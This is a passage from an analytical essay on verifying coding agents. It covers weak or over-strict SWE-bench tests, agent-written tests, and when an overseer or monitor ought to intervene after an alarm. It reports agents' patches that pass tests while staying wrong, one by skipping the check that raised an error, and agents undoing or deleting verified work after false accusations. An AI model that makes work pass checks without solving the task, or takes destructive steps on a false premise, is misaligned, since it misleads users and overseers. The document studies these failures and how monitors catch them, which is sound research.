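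The same holds for a coding agent, except that it tests a program before release, while a recovery block tests each result in service. If the tests are sound, an agent that repeats a mistake in every attempt only wastes time. But if it makes the same mistake in the program and the test, it delivers an incorrect program as finished.

### Wrong patches that pass

Much of the evidence on test strength comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task gives an agent an issue, which is a report of a real problem, and the agent writes a patch, a code change meant to solve it. The patch counts as correct if the issue's previously failing tests now pass and selected older tests still pass. OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter out tasks with unsuitable tests, which left the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

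*UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and identified 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. The additional tests found errors in 170 of the 599 patches (28 per cent) that had passed the original tests for the weak tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, and in 92 of 584 (16 per cent) for those in SWE-bench Verified. The percentages would be lower for the whole benchmark because they cover only tasks with weak tests.

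Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) give an estimate that covers all tasks in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. They examined the passing patches of three tools on SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6 per cent of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6 per cent were certainly wrong. Combining both checks, they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by a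 little over six percentage points.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in a mathematics library. When automatic evaluation was off, the library rejected ordinary points in the plane with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check that raised this error. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the reported error but also let the library accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests did not include such a point.

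These figures also give a rough estimate of s, the strength of the tests. They imply that the tools passed about 58 per cent of the tasks. If 11 per cent of those passes were wrong and every rejected patch was wrong, s was about 0.87. On tasks that an agent gets right one time in ten, more than half of the patches that pass tests of this strength would be wrong.

### What reviewers reject

Human reviewers apply a broader standard than tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed agents' patches without being told who or what had written them. They also approved only 68 per cent of the human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. After adjusting for that approval rate, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' passing patches.

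The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so not every rejected patch was wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human developer would have. Since the agents date from 2024 and 2025, newer ones may do better.

Review by a language model is faster, but it did not help in a comparison reported in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026). Of 44 selected tasks, an agent solved 33 without review, 32 after ordinary review and 33 after review with special guidance. The ordinary review took about ten minutes on average and the guided one about 14. With so few tasks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. The scores were also based on the benchmark's tests, so correcting an error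 that those tests miss would not have raised them.

### Right patches that fail

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. These tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

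METR found little sign of the problem. Its maintainers looked at rejected patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as 19 per cent. OpenAI also chose tasks on which models did badly, which is where faulty tests should be most common.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew its support after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. These include tasks with overly strict tests and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, tasks that are too vague or misleading. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which classified 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable because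 they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. Some tests require a class in the program to have the exact name the original developers chose, which an agent could only guess or remember from training.

Faulty tests cause a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose the tests reject every correct patch in 10 per cent of tasks. They would account for 18 per cent of failures for an agent that solves half of the other tasks, and 53 per cent for one that solves 90 per cent of them. A researcher studying the second agent's failures would therefore mostly find faulty tests.

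### How good are the tests that agents write?

Outside a benchmark, an agent often has to write its own tests for new behaviour. Lu and colleagues measured how often correct patches fail such tests and incorrect patches pass them. They had agents write tests from each task's issue description, then ran the tests on that task's correct and incorrect patches. The study used 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by many different agents.

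If r is the share of correct programs that pass, passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by r/(1 − s) instead of 1/(1 − s). The first two columns of figures below are measured percentages. The last two are estimates of the chance that an accepted program is correct, calculated from those percentages with the formula.

| Tests written by | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Accepted program right, p = 0.5 | Accepted program right, p = 0.1 |
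|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6 | 50.2 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches, but they also rejected or gave no clear result for half of the right ones. This makes them slightly less useful than Claude Opus 5's tests for choosing a program, and no better than the earlier example with s = 0.8 and no false alarms. The estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because test runs with no clear result counted as neither rejections nor acceptances. Lu and colleagues also left out issues that agents found easy to reproduce, so agents' tests may do better on ordinary tasks.

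The measure treats the benchmark's official tests as correct, which is sometimes debatable. In one task, the web server Caddy would not start if a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the old program and passed with the developers' patch. Unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty setting, so a careful programmer could have written the same test.

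### Do more or better tests lead to more solved tasks?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Models that wrote more tests did not solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4 per cent of its runs and solved 71.8 per cent of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6 per cent of its runs and solved 63.4 per cent. Because the models differ in many other ways, Chen and colleagues also compared each model's results under different instructions.

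| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant, but the experiment could not have detected a small effect. For Kimi K2 Thinking, 43 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 56 went the other way. With that many changes in both directions, the net loss would have had to be about 20 tasks, or four percentage points, to be significant. Chen and colleagues say their results do not establish that the agents work equally well without new tests. An operator would have to weigh a possible loss of a few points against a large reduction in computing.

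The agents could also run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without creating a file, so the experiment compares new test files with other ways of checking and provides little evidence about working without any checks. Much of what the agents wrote in these files was not strictly a test, because it printed values without checking them. A printed value reveals an error only if the agent recognises that the value is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements per task that print a value and only five that compare a value with an expected one.

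The evidence that learning to write tests helps an agent repair code is somewhat better. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a small model only on examples of software repair, and other versions on examples of test writing as well. The version with the most test-writing examples solved 71.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on average, compared with 67.5 per cent for the repair-only version. On a set of tasks in several programming languages, it solved 63.3 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent. It also needed about a quarter fewer steps.

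However, that version had three times as much training data, and no version had the same amount of extra data on something else. A closer comparison is between two versions with equal amounts of test-writing data. Lu and colleagues trained one on examples whose tests merely recognised the developers' patch, and the other on examples whose tests also distinguished right from wrong patches. The second version's tests rejected 64.4 per cent of wrong patches, compared with 59.0 for the first, and accepted 50.3 per cent of right ones, compared with 44.0. Its repair rates were 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points higher on three benchmarks. Better tests may have helped a little, but most of the improvement over repair training alone appeared with either kind of test-writing data.

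### When the program and its test share a misunderstanding

Suppose a user asks for a report on "the last seven days", meaning the seven full days before today. The agent thinks the period includes today, so it includes today in both the program and the test's expected result. The program passes, and rerunning the test or adding more tests based on the same reading won't reveal the error.

Suppose an agent's tests miss every error that comes from a misunderstanding they share with the program, but reject 80 per cent of other wrong programs. If 40 per cent of the agent's wrong programs come from such a misunderstanding, the tests reject only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of its wrong programs. By the retry formula, the chance that an accepted program is right then falls from 0.83 to 0.66 for p = 0.5, and from 0.36 to 0.18 for p = 0.1. Even if the tests caught all the other errors, the chance for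 p = 0.5 would reach only 0.71.

Agents' tests are particularly exposed to this problem because they usually require an exact answer. Chen and colleagues analysed tests written by five models, and for each model more than half of the comparisons required an exact answer. The agent has to work out that answer itself, from the same reading of the issue that it used to write the program.

A test may not fail independently of the program it checks. According to Popov and Strigini, people usually trust checkers because a checker is simpler than the program and works differently, so it should fail in different cases. They warn that a similar intuition about independently written programs turned out to be wrong. There is even less reason to expect independent failures when a single model writes both the program and the test.

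Some tests rely less on the agent's interpretation. If a program performs a reversible operation, such as compressing a file, a test can reverse it and compare the result with the original, as Popov and Strigini suggest for checkers in general. The agent doesn't need to predict what the compressed file looks like, but the test would still pass if the agent had chosen the wrong compression format and used it in both directions.

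An example from the user is another safeguard. If the issue includes a command that crashes, the agent can turn it into a test and confirm that the test fails before the repair. The Caddy test failed before the repair and still accepted wrong patches, so reproducing the reported problem is only a minimum. Existing tests by the project's developers are more independent of the agent, but they may not cover the new behaviour. Asking the user which seven days the report should cover would clear up the misunderstanding before it affected the program or the test.

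The size of the problem is still uncertain. Researchers could measure it by running each model's tests on its own wrong patches and on other models' wrong patches for the same tasks. If the tests rejected fewer of the model's own patches, a likely cause would be misunderstandings shared by its tests and patches. Lu and colleagues pooled patches from many models, so their rejection rates may overstate how well an agent's tests detect its own errors.

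## Deciding whether to act on a suspected error

When a computer correctly detects a wrong result, it still has to choose whether to remove the unit that produced it or let the unit try again, in case the fault was transient and has passed. Dugan and Trivedi found that trying again first can lower reliability unless error detection is nearly perfect.

A pair of units without repair shows how good detection has to be. Suppose one unit has just produced an error. Let f be the chance that the fault has passed, and x the chance that a fault still present causes an undetected error that brings down the system. Let P be the chance that a given good unit fails before the end of the mission. Removing the unit leaves a single good one, so the system fails with probability P. If the system handles all later faults correctly, retrying leads to failure with probability

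fP² + (1 − f)[x + (1 − x)P]

This is less than P only if

fP > (1 − f)x

With f = 0.9, a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour and ten hours left, P is about 0.001 and x must be below 0.009, so a retry is justified only if the system catches more than 99.1 per cent of repeated errors. With 1,000 hours left, P is 0.095 and catching 15 per cent is enough, because the system is much more likely to need the second unit on a long mission. Having more spares favours removing the suspect unit, since losing one then matters less.

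### When an intervention pays

A person or program that oversees an agent has a similar choice after an alarm. It can let the agent continue or intervene, for example by undoing the last action or telling the agent to check its work. Four probabilities determine which is better:

- q, the chance that intervention repairs a real error
- r, the chance that the agent repairs a real error unaided
- g, the chance that intervention spoils a sound run
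- v, the probability that the alarm is real

Intervening gains q − r if the alarm is real and loses g if it is false. It pays when

v(q − r) > (1 − v)g

Suppose an error is present at 5 per cent of checks, and the detector catches 80 per cent of errors and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of sound checks. A thousand checks produce, on average, 40 real alarms and 47.5 false ones, so v, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.46. Let q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, which is close to the share of errors that agents repaired unaided on desktop tasks. Intervention is then worthwhile only if g is below 0.25.

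Finding every error would raise this limit only to 0.32. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would raise v to 0.81, and intervention would then be worthwhile even if it ruined every sound run it was applied to.

The value of r has to come from the errors the detector finds, which may be easier to repair than the rest. A detector that responds mainly to error messages will often report problems the agent has also seen. If r were 0.7 for these errors, the limit on g would fall from 0.25 to 0.08.

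### Waiting for more evidence

An overseer can also wait a few steps to see whether the agent repairs the error. Suppose that at each step the agent repairs an open error with probability 0.1, and the recovery window closes with probability 0.1. The agent then repairs half of all errors unaided, as before. Intervention repairs 80 per cent of errors that are still open and none whose window has closed. After five steps, about a third of errors are still open, the agent has repaired a third, and the window has closed on the remaining third. For the errors not yet repaired, q has dropped from 0.8 to 0.39.

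Waiting can still help if later observations show that some alarms were false. The table shows the net number of runs saved per 100 alarms when g is 0.3, assuming that the overseer drops an alarm once the agent has repaired the error.

| Steps waited | No false alarms exposed | 40 per cent of remaining false alarms exposed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| 1 | −5.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −9.3 | 3.5 |
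| 5 | −11.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | −14.8 | 1.4 |

Waiting can help only if false alarms disappear faster than open errors do, which here means faster than 20 per cent per step. Otherwise the overseer should intervene immediately or not at all. The overseer also has no time to wait if the agent's next action would delete the only copy of a file.

### False alarms over a long run

Even a low false-alarm rate per check can make a false alarm likely over a whole run. If checks are independent and each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an error-free run has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 checks without a false alarm. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 10 per cent over those 100 checks would require a rate of about 0.1 per cent per check.

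The formula for an agent's long-run reliability can include this harm as an extra failure rate. Suppose the detector checks every step and the overseer responds to every alarm immediately. Undetected errors and failed repairs then cause lasting harm with probability 0.013 per step, and false alarms add 0.0475g. Without intervention, the total probability of lasting harm would be 0.025 per step, and the agent would complete 100 steps 8 per cent of the time. Intervention raises this success rate to 27 per cent if g is zero and 17 per cent if g is 0.1, but leaves it at 8 per cent if g is 0.25. If g is 0.1, cutting false alarms to 1 per cent of checks would raise the success rate from 17 to 25 per cent.

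*Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor designed to limit the probability of a false alarm over a complete run. With a small coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, the monitor cut the text the model processed by 34 per cent. The share of correct outputs rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the monitor's false-positive rate was 13.6 per cent.

If every alarm stopped the run, these percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones. The user would receive fewer wrong patches but three fewer correct ones. The rate for successful runs is imprecise because it is based on only 22 runs, and its 95 per cent interval is about 3 to 35 per cent.

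### How good the detectors are

The monitor in *Failure as a Process* read only the beginning of each run and judged whether the run was already past lock-in. Its alarms were correct 82 per cent of the time. It detected 18.2 per cent of the runs past lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8 per cent when also given the requirements. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3 to 22 per cent.

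The monitor's median lead time before lock-in was zero, so a typical alarm came too late for the agent to recover, though it could still prevent wasted steps. Its precision was 82 per cent in the test but may be lower in ordinary use, because half of the test runs had failed. It raised false alarms on 2 to 3 per cent of the early parts of successful runs. If only one check in 20 came after lock-in, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent would make v about 0.38.

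Models also have trouble locating errors in finished runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best scores were 26.8 per cent on software tasks, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3 per cent on terminal tasks, by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2 per cent on the biology runs, which were much shorter. An overseer that undoes the wrong step may leave the mistake in place and discard good work.

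Judging whether a run contained an error was easier, but the models differed greatly in how often they flagged one. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82 per cent of failed runs, and its precision implies that it also flagged 55 per cent of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32 per cent of failed runs and 17 per cent of correct ones. If intervention did serious damage, GPT-5.5 would be a poor trigger for it, even though it found far more failures.

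Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, to label each step correct or wrong. For failed runs, the training reward multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct by the share of wrong steps it labelled wrong. Labelling every step correct therefore scored zero for the steps, whereas averaging the two shares would have given it half the maximum. Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models it was compared with.

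Scout was used to choose among several finished runs of the same task, not to interrupt an agent. This raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. A wrong choice can discard a good run but cannot disrupt one in progress. However, the method requires several complete runs per task and doesn't suit work with outside effects, such as sending an email.

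To apply the rule, an overseer also needs to estimate r. ReCoF, a method from *When to Intervene?*, predicts whether an agent will repair an error unaided. It combines classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's assessment of the task and the last five steps. Its Macro-F1 was 73 to 74 per cent for three agents. F1 combines precision and recall, and Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for repaired and unrepaired errors. Asking a language model directly for a prediction scored 62 to 73 per cent.

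ReCoF was right about 70 per cent of the time when it predicted that an error would remain. But the test gave ReCoF the location of each error, so the result does not include false alarms. The researchers also did not carry out any interventions, and an error that the agent can't repair may be impossible for anyone else to repair.

### What happened when overseers intervened

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested interventions triggered by a small model that predicts failure. The model scored a failing example as riskier than a succeeding one about 94 per cent of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded a threshold, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's input.

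On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, no form of intervention worked better than leaving the agent alone. With the least harmful form, the success rate fell from 64.0 to 38.5 per cent for MiniMax-M2.1 and from 57.0 to 54.7 per cent for Qwen-3-8B, and was unchanged for GLM-4.7. The harm done by the same detector therefore depended heavily on how the agent responded to being interrupted.

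For Qwen-3-8B, success was at least three percentage points below the baseline at all six thresholds tested. At the standard threshold, success was 51 per cent, compared with 49 per cent when the software intervened equally often at random. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening during those steps.

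Intervention did help on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where the agents usually failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 per cent of the time without help. Intervention rescued about 12 per cent of the failures and spoiled about 56 per cent of the successes, which gives

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or a gain of between four and five percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding a warning raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

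The 56 per cent is not a good estimate of g, because an agent's results can vary between runs even when nobody intervenes. If every run succeeded independently 10.7 per cent of the time, the average in the pilot, a second run would fail on 89 per cent of the tasks that the first had solved. A pilot can still show whether to intervene by comparing overall success with and without intervention, but measuring rescue and harm separately requires closer control over the runs.

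Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, provide that control by continuing each run twice from the same state, once with an intervention and once without. Their agent also worked in ALFWorld. The usual intervention was mild, in that the software made the agent look around again and added the result to its input. Among 93 runs that would have succeeded without intervention, looking again immediately made six fail, so g was about 0.06. In a separate set of 67 tasks, telling the agent to reconsider its plan lowered success by 15 percentage points.

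The researchers also gave the agent information that was two actions out of date. Looking again one action later rescued 15 runs and spoiled 4, for a net gain of 11, compared with a net gain of 7 from looking again immediately. This fits the idea that a short wait can help, but the difference is too small to establish it.

New information explained only some of the rescues. In a further test, having the agent look again rescued ten runs, and eight of these also succeeded when the software hid what the agent would have seen. Any disturbance may put a failing run on a different path that sometimes leads to success, but it can also divert a run that was going well.

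Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to intervene only when the predicted benefit outweighed the risk. It rescued 11 of 300 test runs and harmed 2, raising the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent. It did not intervene in any of the 75 runs in which the agent had correct information. A detector that responded to unusual observations, and intervened about as often, rescued 6 runs and harmed none. The trained program's success rate was one percentage point higher than the detector's, which could be chance.

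### Predicting benefit instead of failure

Handing over a task that is likely to fail does not always save it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed agents' runs to a chosen point and then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among ALFWorld cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent and quitting in 48 per cent. A rule based on risk alone treats these cases alike, so it leads either to hopeless handovers or to quitting runs that an expert could save.

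Training the predictor on what happened after a handover, with everything else fixed, reduced the average loss relative to the best action in each case from 0.51 to 0.09. Rescaling the scores to make the predicted risks more accurate did not help, because it left the cases in the same order.

A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the expert for much smaller agents. The program that considered the value of a handover succeeded in 45 per cent of runs and used the expert in 35 per cent, while the risk-based rule succeeded in 37 per cent and used the expert in 48 per cent. The program's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where intervening only meant having the same model try again.

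Reports from systems in use don't usually separate q from r. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) used more than 10,000 real runs to test a system that sends corrective advice to coding agents. They report that it resolved 90 per cent of the misbehaviours that needed a single intervention. If the agents would have corrected half of those misbehaviours unaided, the advice made the difference in only 40 per cent of them. *Sentry* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a failure has stopped after its advice and stores only the lessons that pass. This screens out useless advice, but it can still credit advice for repairs the agent would have made anyway.

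### Reducing the harm from a false alarm

Language models may intervene too readily when they oversee other models. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acting as teachers interrupted a student model often and early, even when the student would have reached the right answer. On brain teasers, human teachers waited longer. Teachers intervened less often when they had full information, so an overseer that has the right answer or the task's requirements may raise fewer false alarms.

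An agent can also cause damage by believing a false alarm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined what agents do when a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake, and tested safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. One safeguard, an instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing or deleting verified work, reduced the severity of false confessions by about 57 per cent. Another blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request again. This reduced overcorrection by about 72 per cent, although the agents made more false confessions than they did with the instruction.

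If g fell by the same proportion, from 0.3 to about 0.08, intervening immediately in the earlier example would produce a net gain of about 9 runs per 100 alarms instead of a net loss of 2.6, even with the same detector.
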